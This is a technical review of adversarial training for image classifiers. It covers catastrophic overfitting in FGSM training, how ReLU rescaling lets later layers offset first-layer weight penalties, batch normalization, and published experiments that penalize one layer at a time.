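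| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 32 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 94 |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46% | 49 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 49 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 117 |

NuAT scores within half a point of PGD training and takes less than half the time. Plain FGSM scores 37% rather than zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually one from before any collapse. The ELLE result shows why testing with PGD alone is not enough. The spread across its three runs suggests that one network kept about 37% accuracy under PGD but only about 3% under AutoAttack.

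*SORA* (2026) lists random noise, penalties and adaptive step sizes among the remedies for catastrophic overfitting. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found that softer labels and a loss that balances clean and robust performance greatly narrow the gap between one-step and multi-step training against sparse attacks, which alter only a few pixels.

Researchers agree less about why the collapse happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had learned to share between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism* compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a trigger planted in its training images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. These descriptions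 are compatible with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's. A network that uses the perturbation to predict the label must respond very differently to the clean image and the FGSM image, so it can't be locally linear.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse, with the weights of an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 saved every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD directions had begun to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier. Images with the smallest margins tended to lose robustness first. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, even though ten-step PGD broke the network. Pan suggests, informally and without a separate test, that a saturated softmax could create flat regions where short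 attacks stall.

Pan also moved the weights gradually from a running average of their recent values, at which the network was still robust, to their values after collapse. The FGSM training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, but accuracy under PGD fell by a relative 69% to 77%. The FGSM loss is therefore nearly the same for a robust network and a collapsed one, which is strong evidence that PGD training constrains something that FGSM training does not.

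Controlling it does not require many attack steps. Pan's own method uses a one-step attack, penalizes differences between the clean and attacked scores, and resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. None of its four CIFAR-10 runs ended in collapse, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, matching the PGD result in the benchmark. One of its penalties is the squared distance between the clean and attacked scores. This has the same form as Roth and colleagues' Jacobian penalty, except that the direction comes from a single gradient step. Training with that penalty alone was stable but produced less robust models.

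## Whether small first-layer weights imply small input gradients

In a linear classifier, small weights mean a small input gradient, but in a deep network the gradient depends on every layer. Shrinking the first-layer weights shrinks the gradient if the later layers don't change, but in a ReLU network the later layers can grow and cancel the effect exactly. So small first-layer weights can explain resistance to FGSM only if something in training stops the later layers from growing.

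### The input gradient as a product of layers

Take a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, where $W_1$ multiplies the pixels. For a given image, every ReLU is either on or off. Let $D_l$ be the activation mask of layer $l$, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Let $e$ be the list of class probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. The chain rule gives

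$$g = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2 \cdots D_{L-1} W_L^\top e.$$

Backpropagation evaluates this product from right to left. It starts with the error in the probabilities and carries it back through each layer, setting it to zero at any unit that is off. The final step is to multiply by the first layer's weights.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix lengthens it by at most the matrix's largest singular value, $\|W\|_2$, and a mask never lengthens it. Therefore

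$$\|g\|_2 \le \|e\|_2 \, \|W_1\|_2 \, \|W_2\|_2 \cdots \|W_L\|_2,$$

where $\|e\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) proves the same bound for the steepest slope that a ReLU network's output has anywhere. Making every layer small from the start would lower the bound, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this kills the output signal in a deep network and makes training impossible.

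FGSM depends on the L1 norm of $g$. Let $w_j$ be the weights of first-layer unit $j$, and $h_j$ the slope of the loss with respect to that unit's weighted sum. Then $g = \sum_j h_j w_j$, and to first order the damage from FGSM is

$$\epsilon\|g\|_1 \le \epsilon \sum_j |h_j| \, \|w_j\|_1.$$

By the first-layer argument, the attack can shift a unit's sum by at most $\epsilon\|w_j\|_1$. How much that shift changes the loss also depends on $h_j$, which contains the weights of all the later layers.

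The norm-product bound is usually far too high. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because it is easy to compute, but also as "overly conservative". It is loose whenever the layers' most sensitive directions fail to line up, as in a network with two inputs, two hidden units and the score

$$0.1\max(0, 10x_1) + 10\max(0, 0.1x_2).$$

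The first layer stretches $x_1$ most, while the second layer is most sensitive to the other unit. The product of the two layer norms is about 100, but when both units are on, the gradient is $(1, 1)$, with length 1.41.

The bound also ignores the masks. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, Avant and Morgansen (2020) calculated bounds that hold only near a given input, so they can account for which units are on. These bounds were tighter than the norm product on AlexNet and some smaller image networks, especially for small perturbations.

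Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) write the gradient as a sum over paths in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, which makes cancellation easier to see. A path runs from one pixel to one output through one unit per layer. If all the units on a path are on, the path contributes the product of its weights, and the slope of a score with respect to a pixel is the sum of these products over all paths from that pixel to that score. Positive and negative products cancel. Each product contains exactly one first-layer weight, which counts no more than the weights from the other layers.

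### Moving weight from one layer to the next

For any positive number $c$, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and offset by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling symmetry applies to each hidden unit separately, with any positive scale factor. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys symmetries of this kind.

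A single hidden unit with incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weight $v$ gives the score $v\max(0, u \cdot x)$. When the unit is on, the input gradient of the score is $v\,u$. The table shows three versions of the same unit.

| $u$ | $v$ | $\lVert u\rVert_2^2$ | $v^2$ | Sum | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 2 | 25 | 4 | 29 | (6, 8) |
| (1.90, 2.53) | 3.16 | 10 | 10 | 20 | (6, 8) |
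| (0.3, 0.4) | 20 | 0.25 | 400 | 400.25 | (6, 8) |

The first layer's squared norm is 100 times smaller in the last row than in the first, but FGSM lowers the score by the same amount. At the input $(1, 1)$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it lowers the weighted sum from 7 to 6.3 in the first row and from 0.7 to 0.63 in the last. In both rows, the score falls from 14 to 12.6.

A penalty on the first layer alone therefore doesn't favour one function over another. Whatever function the network computes, training can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero by shrinking $W_1$ and enlarging $W_2$. The penalized loss can get as low as the unpenalized one, however strong the penalty is. An L1 penalty has the same weakness, since the L1 norm of $u$ falls from 7 to 0.7 in the example.

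The norm-product bound also changes when units are rescaled by different factors. In the two-unit network above, setting both first-layer weights to 1 and adjusting the outgoing weights to keep the function the same lowers the product from 100 to 1.41, which is exactly the length of the gradient. The same function can therefore look very sensitive or quite robust when judged by its layer norms.

### Penalizing both layers

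An equal penalty on both layers is harder to get around. Multiplying $u$ by $c$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ gives a total of $c^2\|u\|_2^2 + v^2/c^2$, which is smallest when the two terms are equal. The minimum is

$$2\,\|u\|_2\,|v| = 2 \times 5 \times 2 = 20,$$

or $10 + 10$, as in the middle row of the table. This is twice the L2 norm of the gradient, which is 10. The only way to lower the penalty further is to make the unit less sensitive to its input.

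Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *PathProx* that this balance holds for every ReLU unit in a network with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, and for every channel in a convolutional network. With many units, the penalty adds up their separate sensitivities, so it can still overstate the gradient when the units' contributions cancel. The penalty also controls the gradient's L2 norm, while FGSM exploits its L1 norm. For a single unit, replacing $\|u\|_2^2$ with $\|u\|_1^2$ would fix this mismatch. The minimum penalty would then be $2 \times 7 \times 2 = 28$, twice the gradient's L1 norm of 14.

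If the two penalties have different strengths, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the minimum is $2\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}\,\|u\|_2|v|$. Making either layer's penalty 100 times stronger makes this minimum ten times larger. If either strength is zero, the minimum is zero.

The same calculation works for $L$ layers without offsets. Let $\|W\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights, which is never less than its largest singular value. The smallest total penalty that rescaling the layers can reach is

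$$L\,(\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_L)^{1/L}\,\big(\|W_1\|_F \|W_2\|_F \cdots \|W_L\|_F\big)^{2/L}.$$

If the penalty is equally strong on each layer, adjacent layers have the same squared norm at any local minimum of the penalized loss. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows a version of this result that includes offsets.

The formula depends only on the product of the layers' penalty strengths. If training reached the minimum, strengthening the first layer's penalty would therefore lead to the same functions as strengthening any other layer's penalty by the same factor. Changing one layer's penalty also has little effect in a deep network. In a ten-layer network, making one layer's penalty 100 times stronger is equivalent to making every layer's penalty 58% stronger.

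### What slows the compensation in practice

These results apply to minima, and training stops long before it has explored every rescaling. Without a penalty and with very small steps, training doesn't rescale units at all. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that the difference between a unit's squared outgoing and incoming weights, $v^2 - \|u\|_2^2$, then stays constant.

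Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, give the equations for a ReLU unit with an equal penalty on both layers, under which this difference shrinks exponentially. Removing the penalty from the outgoing weight changes the result. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|_2^2$ alone,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(v^2 - \|u\|_2^2\big) = 2\lambda\|u\|_2^2,$$

where time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weight does move into the second layer, but more and more slowly as $\|u\|_2^2$ falls.

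Suppose the data hold the example unit's function fixed, so that $\|u\|_2|v|$ stays at 10. The solution to the equation then has $\|u\|_2^2$ falling from 25 to 10 in time $0.67/\lambda$, but taking $402/\lambda$ to reach 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, no momentum and $\lambda = 0.0005$, it takes about 13,000 steps to reach 10 and 8 million to reach 0.25. A run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 has about 78,000 steps, which would bring $\|u\|_2^2$ to about 3. So an ordinary run could shrink the first layer's squared norm by a factor of eight without changing the input gradient, but would not bring it close to zero. With a penalty 100 times stronger, $\|u\|_2^2$ would reach 0.25 in about 80,000 steps.

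While the penalty shrinks $u$, it also changes the function slightly, because the loss can offset the shrinkage only if the fit is slightly distorted. This distortion is 20 times smaller at $\|u\|_2^2 = 0.25$ than at the balanced point, so a first-layer penalty acts most like a constraint early in training. This may be why Goodfellow and colleagues' first-layer L1 penalty could stop a network from learning, even though the later layers could in principle have compensated.

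Random variation between batches also counteracts the compensation. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that, in a simple model with one weight per layer, training on random batches makes the two weights equal in size, while training on the full data preserves their initial imbalance.

The learning rate sets another limit. The curvature of the loss with respect to $u$ grows with $v^2$, which rises from 4 to 400 in the example. A learning rate that was safe for the first version may therefore be far too high for the last. *Path-SGD* (2015) shows that two networks that differ only by rescaling can compute very different functions after one update.

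Rescaling can change what individual units learn. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, trained eight units that started with the same direction and the same contribution to the output. When all eight also had the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights, they learned the feature together. When one had a large outgoing weight relative to its incoming weights and the other seven had the reverse, that one learned the feature alone and the others' contributions vanished. Both networks learned the same function, but the problem was simple, with a single feature. On real images, a first-layer penalty could change the final function by changing the course of training, even though it doesn't rule any function out.

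*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that the continuous rescaling symmetry does not hold for sigmoid and tanh, which level off for large inputs. With these activations, a first-layer penalty does affect the function, though not necessarily in a helpful way. For example, a tanh unit with a weighted sum of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1 outputs 0.96 and has a slope of 0.07. Dividing the incoming weights by 10 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 10 moves the unit onto the steep part of the curve, where it outputs 1.97 and has a slope of 0.96. The input gradient is almost 14 times larger even though the first-layer weights are smaller.

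### Batch normalization

Most image networks contain layers that make the size of the preceding weights almost irrelevant. Batch normalization takes each unit's weighted sum, subtracts its mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift. Suppose the weighted sum for $u = (3, 4)$ has a standard deviation of 1 over the batch. For $u = (0.3, 0.4)$ the standard deviation is 0.1, and after the division the two units are identical. (At test time the network uses averages stored during training, which will have shrunk along with the weights.)

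Here the normalization itself cancels any change in the length of $u$, so only the direction of $u$ matters and no later layer has to compensate. The learned scale does affect the output, but *Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that training can shrink the scale and shift while enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate, or the reverse, just as it can with $u$ and $v$ in an ordinary ReLU unit.

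An L2 penalty on the weights of a normalized layer mostly changes the speed of training. According to earlier work reviewed in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025), the direction of these weights changes at an effective learning rate of $\eta/\|w\|_2^2$, where $\eta$ is the nominal rate, so halving the weights quadruples the effective rate. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows that the ratio of the weight gradient's norm to the weight norm should settle at $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta}$ in every normalized layer, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at a constant learning rate, the ratios quickly converged to this value. The same theory makes the weight norm proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, so a penalty 16 times stronger would halve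 it. The weight norm in such a layer is therefore a better indicator of the training settings than of how the network responds to its input.

Very strong penalties on these weights cause a different problem, sudden spikes in the loss. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, proved that halving the normalized weights quadruples the curvature of the loss with respect to them. They tracked the first layer's norm in small networks with batch normalization and found that the loss spiked when that norm stayed below a threshold predicted from the learning rate and the curvature.

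*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that in an idealized model of training, an L2 penalty changes only the length of normalized weights, while a penalty on the sum of a matrix's singular values also changes their direction. An L1 penalty should also change their direction, so it could make first-layer filters sparser even when the filters' size has no effect.

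In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested how normalization and weight decay interact. They trained a network with two hidden layers, with or without batch normalization in one of those layers, on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. They attacked it with an iterated form of FGSM, using 100 steps and a budget of 0.1 on pixel values scaled to unit variance.

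| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no batch normalization | 98.19% | 53.2% |
| No penalty, batch normalization | 98.22% | 8.6% |
| L2 penalty, no batch normalization | 97.62% | 87.9% |
| L2 penalty, batch normalization | 96.23% | 66.2% |

Normalizing one layer greatly reduced robustness, with and without weight decay. But weight decay still improved the normalized network's robustness by 58 points. Galloway and colleagues explain that networks don't usually normalize every layer, so the penalty still acts on the rest. Normalization therefore makes weight norms meaningless only in the layers where it is applied, and a penalty on the whole network can work even if penalizing the first layer has no direct effect. The large gain also shows that weight decay can provide real protection on an easy dataset without training on adversarial examples.

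The strongest evidence for the gradient account comes from CIFAR-10 networks in which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average input gradient almost determined vulnerability. These networks had batch normalization after every convolution, so the norms of their convolutional weights had no direct effect on the function each network computed and could not have caused the differences in vulnerability.

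### Predictions for one-layer penalties

Penalizing one layer at a time, without adversarial examples, should distinguish the first-layer version of the weight account from the gradient account. The table gives the expected effect on FGSM accuracy at a small perturbation budget. The gradient column is based on the gradient account and the rescaling results above. Its first three rows assume a ReLU network without normalization.

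| Penalty | If small first-layer weights cause robustness | If small input gradients cause robustness |
|---|---|---|
| L2 on the first layer only | Large gain | Gain fades as later layers grow |
| L2 on one later layer only | Little gain | Gain fades as other layers grow |
| Weight decay everywhere, with extra on one layer | Gain mainly when that layer is the first | Modest gain, similar for every layer |
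| L2 on a normalized first layer | Large gain | No direct effect |
| Input-gradient penalty | Gain only if first-layer weights shrink | Large gain |

The similarity between layers in the gradient column holds only at the minimum. In a run of ordinary length, layers could differ because they learn at different speeds or start with weights of different sizes. A somewhat larger gain from the first layer would therefore be weak evidence for the first-layer account, though stronger if the later layers had not grown and the gain persisted through longer training.

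Rescaling can also reduce a penalty on the gradient with respect to a hidden layer, this time by making the first-layer weights larger and the later weights smaller. Among gradient penalties, only one on the input gradient is unaffected by rescaling. In the single-unit example, the slope of the score with respect to the unit's output is $v = 2$. Changing the weights to $u = (30, 40)$ and $v = 0.2$ makes that slope ten times smaller but leaves the input gradient at $(6, 8)$.

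If adversarial training does more than shrink weights or input gradients, no one-layer penalty should match it at the usual perturbation size of 8/255, even one that produces equally small input gradients. The penalized network should do relatively well under FGSM at small perturbation sizes but fall behind under PGD as the size grows, because the penalty doesn't control which units switch on or off between the clean and attacked images. Adding a first-layer penalty to FGSM training might prevent catastrophic overfitting by limiting the growth of a single dominant filter, such as the one Andriushchenko and Flammarion found. But that filter's output weights also grew, so by the rescaling argument a penalty on those weights should work about as well.

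## What happens when one layer is penalised at a time

Nobody appears to have tested these predictions by penalizing the weights of each layer in turn, even in a small network. The closest experiments penalize only the first layer, penalize a layer's output instead of its weights, or add the penalty to adversarial training.

### Weight penalties without adversarial examples

In the earliest of these experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, on MNIST with an L1 penalty on the first layer. With a penalty coefficient of 0.0025, the network got stuck with an error of more than 5% on its training images. With smaller coefficients, the network trained successfully, but the penalty gave no regularization benefit. Adversarial training of the same kind of network worked well with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a hundred times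 larger than the 0.0025 penalty coefficient.

The gap looks surprising because the strength of the L1 penalty corresponds to $\epsilon$ in a linear model. The likely reason for it is that the penalty adds up the weights of every unit, although no single perturbation could push all the units in their worst directions at once. A first layer with 784 pixels and 240 units has at least 188,160 weights. If their average size is 0.01, a penalty of strength 0.0025 comes to about 4.7, twice the loss of a network that guesses at random among ten digits.

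Goodfellow and colleagues seem to use "regularization benefit" to mean lower error on clean test images. Adversarial training reduced that error from 0.94% to 0.84%. They give no FGSM error for the penalised networks. The experiment is therefore evidence that a first-layer L1 penalty can't replace adversarial training as a way to improve clean accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the penalty made the networks any more robust.

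In another experiment, they applied the attack to the hidden units during training instead of to the pixels. When the units had no upper limit, training made their activations very large, which the rescaling symmetry allows, so a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered to the later layers. With units that level off, activations can't grow this way, and perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input.

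Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, penalized the squared largest singular value of every layer except the last. In a network with one hidden layer, this penalizes only the first layer. They compared this with no penalty and with the same penalty on both layers, using XOR and MNIST. In XOR, the inputs are four points at the corners of a square, and the label depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. They measured robustness with an attack that uses only the network's predictions to search for the nearest misclassified point in the L2 norm.

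On both tasks, penalizing only the first layer increased the average distance to that point more than penalizing both layers did. On MNIST, it also reduced clean accuracy less. The layer norms in the XOR networks help explain the difference. When only the first layer was penalized, its norm stayed under control and the last layer's grew. When both layers were penalized, the last layer's norm came down but the first layer's did not.

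This is the best evidence that penalizing the first layer has a special effect. The last layer compensated, as the rescaling argument predicts, but the network still became more robust. By the same argument, penalizing both layers should constrain the function more than penalizing one, at least if training reaches the minimum of the penalized loss, but here it constrained the function less.

Training was probably too short to reach that minimum, because Yang and colleagues applied the penalty only during the last 30% of training on XOR and the last 20% on MNIST. The XOR network also used GELU, for which the rescaling symmetry is not exact. GELU is close to $z/2 + 0.4z^2$ near zero and approaches a ReLU further out. Smaller incoming weights keep the units' inputs near zero, so shrinking these weights can change the function even if the outgoing weights grow.

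The penalty may also work by changing the first layer's shape, not its size. Yang and colleagues derive it from a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For an attack limited to a radius $R$, the bound is

$$\frac{\cos\theta\;\|\Phi(x)\|_2}{\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le R}\|\nabla\Phi(x')\|_2},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the list of hidden features, $\nabla\Phi$ is the matrix of their slopes with respect to the input, and $\theta$ is the angle between the features and the weights that separate the correct class from the wrong one. Without offsets, dividing a ReLU network's first-layer weights by ten divides the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, and the bound stays the same. It improves only if the steepest slope falls relative to the size of the features. A penalty on the largest singular value can achieve that by making the layer's most sensitive direction less dominant.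 An ordinary L2 penalty, which pulls every weight down by the same fraction, is less suited to it.

To check whether the features themselves had improved, Yang and colleagues replaced the last layer of the MNIST networks with one fitted by logistic regression. The networks whose first layer they had penalized were still the most robust, and this time their clean accuracy did not fall. However, the regression had its own L2 penalty. If the first layer's outputs are smaller, the new last layer needs larger weights to reach the same scores, but the L2 penalty limits their size. Some of the gain could therefore come from the new last layer. Fitting that layer without a penalty, or scaling the features to a common size first, would have ruled this out.

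In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, leaving the last layer out of the penalty made little difference. Both versions of the penalty improved clean accuracy and robustness by similar amounts, mostly by moving the decision boundary away from images that had been very close to it. One would expect this in a deep network, where the last layer is one of many. Yang and colleagues suggest switching the penalty on and off for individual layers as future work.

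### Penalties on a layer's output

A penalty that ignores the scale of a layer's activations avoids the problem of compensation. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, based one such penalty on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. If the directions in which the recorded activity varies across images are ranked from most variance to least, the variance along the $n$th direction is roughly proportional to $1/n$. The penalty pushes a layer of an artificial network towards the same pattern from the tenth direction onwards. It compares each variance with a target scaled to match the tenth, so multiplying all the layer's activations by a constant does not change the penalty.

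The first test used a network with a single hidden layer of 2,000 units, trained on MNIST with a penalty on that layer's output and no adversarial examples. The penalty made the network considerably more robust to both FGSM and 40-step PGD, though still far less robust than the best defences of the time. Small weights can't be the reason for the improvement.

In deeper networks, the first layer alone did not explain the results. Nassar and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, penalizing either the last hidden layer or all three. Penalizing all three helped, but penalizing only the last did not make the networks robust. In a small convolutional network, the two versions did about equally well. Nassar and colleagues also forced the second hidden layer to vary equally in every direction, the opposite of the $1/n$ pattern. This made the networks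 much less robust, and in the fully connected one, penalizing the last hidden layer did not restore the lost robustness. So changing a middle layer can remove robustness without restricting the first layer's weights. Nassar and colleagues never penalized the first hidden layer alone, which would have been the most useful comparison here.

A penalty on the Jacobian did better in these tests than the $1/n$ penalty, but its effect also depends on which layer it is applied to. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) compares a penalty on how sensitive the final scores are to the pixels with one on how sensitive the layer before is. The second penalty leaves out the last layer's weights. On MNIST, the penalty on the final scores worked significantly better. This could be because the last layer can compensate for the other penalty by amplifying whatever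 sensitivity remains in the layer before it. If so, fixing the last layer's weights during training should have closed the gap, but doing so had mixed results.

### A first-layer penalty inside FGSM training

Li and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on the first layer. They trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 for 110 epochs and looked for low-compute ways to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Without a remedy, catastrophic overfitting began at the 11th epoch, when the L2 norm of the input gradient jumped about sixfold.

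That jump led them to try two penalties. One, which they call GradNorm, is the L2 norm of the input gradient. The other, WeightNorm, is the distance between the first layer's outputs on the clean image and on the attacked one. The first layer is a convolution, which is linear, so if $\omega_1$ stands for its weights, this difference is

$$\omega_1(x+\delta) - \omega_1 x = \omega_1\delta.$$

They hold $\delta$ fixed when they compute the weight update, so the penalty acts only on $\omega_1$ and needs no second derivatives.

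WeightNorm depends on how strongly a layer's filters respond to the current attack, so despite its name it doesn't measure the size of the weights. Suppose two 3 × 3 filters both have an L1 norm of 1. The first averages the nine pixels, with weights of 1/9. The second has 0.5 at the centre and −0.125 at each of the four nearest neighbours, so it responds to differences between pixels. If an attack raises all nine pixels by $\epsilon$, the first filter's output changes by $\epsilon$ and the second's doesn't change. If the attack instead raises and lowers alternate pixels by $\epsilon$ in a chessboard pattern, the first filter's output changes by $\epsilon/9$ and the second's by $\epsilon$. An L1 weight penalty is the same for both filters, but WeightNorm differs between them and changes with the attack. Training can therefore lower WeightNorm by making the filters respond less to the attack,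 without shrinking their weights.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | not reported | 0% | not reported | 40 |
| FGSM with a random start | 86.3% | 45.4% | 41.0% | not reported |
| FGSM with first-layer penalty (WeightNorm) | 81.7% | 46.9% | 42.8% | 42 |
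| FGSM with input-gradient penalty (GradNorm) | 82.3% | 45.9% | 42.7% | 109 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.6% | 44.0% | 56 |
| PGD, ten steps | 82.6% | 51.9% | 48.2% | not reported |

The first-layer penalty was as effective as the input-gradient penalty and took less than 40% of the time. It prevented the collapse at every tested strength between 6 and 12. But with either penalty, the network scored more than five points below PGD training under AutoAttack.

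In a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, a random start no longer prevented the collapse, but both penalties did. The first-layer penalty reached 44.8% under AutoAttack and the input-gradient penalty 46.1%, compared with 52.2% for PGD training. With PreActResNet-18 at a budget of 16/255, both penalties gave 25.1% under PGD and about 59% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the task, they gave 23.1% and 22.3%. Because the two penalties measure such different things, their similar scores suggest a shared effect, most likely that both keep FGSM training from collapsing.

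Li and colleagues' combinations of remedies support this reading. FGSM training also works if the attack is computed from images with 30% of the pixels masked, or if the network combines a smooth activation function with a first layer that moves its filters two pixels at a time instead of one. They added the first-layer penalty to both of these remedies.

| Other remedy | PGD, no penalty | PGD, with penalty | AutoAttack, no penalty | AutoAttack, with penalty |
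|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.9% | not reported | 42.8% |
| Masked pixels | 48.5% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Smooth activation and larger stride | 49.8% | 49.6% | 46.4% | 46.0% |

The penalty slightly lowered the scores in the last two rows, whereas it should have raised them if a smaller first-layer response were itself a major source of robustness. The differences in the last row are too small to mean much, since the reported variation comes from repeated evaluations of the last checkpoint. The masked-pixel result with the penalty also matches the result for the penalty alone to the last digit, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. Still, neither row shows any benefit from the penalty once something else has prevented the collapse.

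The experiment has other limits as a test of the first-layer account. Every run already used ordinary weight decay with a strength of 0.0005 on the whole network, and plain FGSM training still collapsed. Li and colleagues did not try the penalty on the second layer or the tenth. They note that applying the same penalty to the final scores is an earlier method called adversarial logit pairing, but they didn't run it for comparison. They also don't report the first layer's norm or the input gradient in the networks trained with WeightNorm. The results show that controlling the first layer is enough to stabilize FGSM training, but they don't show that it is the best layer to control or that its weights became small.

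Changing the first layer's design can also help. In the same experiments, increasing its stride from one pixel to two prevented the collapse at 8/255, with 47.2% accuracy under PGD, but not at 16/255. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, did not use adversarial training. They gave the first layer more and larger filters and a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. They report that these networks were more robust than other designs trained without adversarial examples, and competitive with adversarially trained ones. The new layer weakened high-frequency patterns in the image, the fine detail in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The method used no weight penalty, so its success would be due to the first layer but not to small weights.

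It isn't obvious that the first layer is always the right one to treat. Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, choose the layer by measurement. They attack an ordinarily trained network and compute, for each layer $l$,

$$\frac{\|\phi_l(x) - \phi_l(\hat{x})\|}{\|\phi_l(x)\|},$$

where $\phi_l$ is the layer's output, $x$ the clean image and $\hat{x}$ the attacked one. Layers whose relative change is well above the average go on a list of the most vulnerable, and the method then adds a penalty for a layer on that list to adversarial training. Dividing by the size of the clean output removes the effect of scale, so shrinking a layer's weights wouldn't by itself take it off the list, at least in a network without offsets. Khalooei and colleagues report that the penalty raised accuracy under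 larger perturbations by 21.79% on MNIST and 10.73% on CIFAR-10 compared with the same adversarial training without it. These gains support penalizing a chosen layer as an addition to adversarial training. They don't tell us what the penalty would do on its own.

### Gains that depend on the attack

Some recent comparisons of layer penalties and weight penalties report much higher robustness than any of these, but their own results suggest that the attacks they used were too weak.

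In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) penalized the angle between a layer's features and the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. The penalty is zero when the two point in the same direction. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, applying the penalty to the first layer alone or to the first three layers, and averaged the results over five runs. In the table, APGD is the automated PGD attack from AutoAttack, and the targeted version pushes each image towards a particular wrong class.

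| Attack | No defence | PGD training | First layer only | First three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4% | 53.2% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 73.2% | 74.6% |
| Square Attack | 8.1% | 27.9% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| APGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| "AutoAttack" | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.4% | 86.5% |

The gradient-free Square Attack does far more damage to the penalized networks than PGD does, which is a standard sign of gradient masking, so the first-layer penalty's strong FGSM result may overstate its robustness. Under targeted APGD, the penalized networks' accuracy falls to around 20%, below that of PGD-trained networks. The last row can't be a correct measure of accuracy under AutoAttack, because a network with 0.1% accuracy under APGD can't have 86.3% under a suite that includes APGD.

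The theory behind the penalty also has a gap. Lin and colleagues argue that if the input gradient points along the image, perturbations at right angles to the image do no harm to first order. But FGSM isn't restricted to such perturbations. Its first-order effect is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the input gradient, so aligning the gradient with the image doesn't protect against FGSM unless that norm also shrinks.

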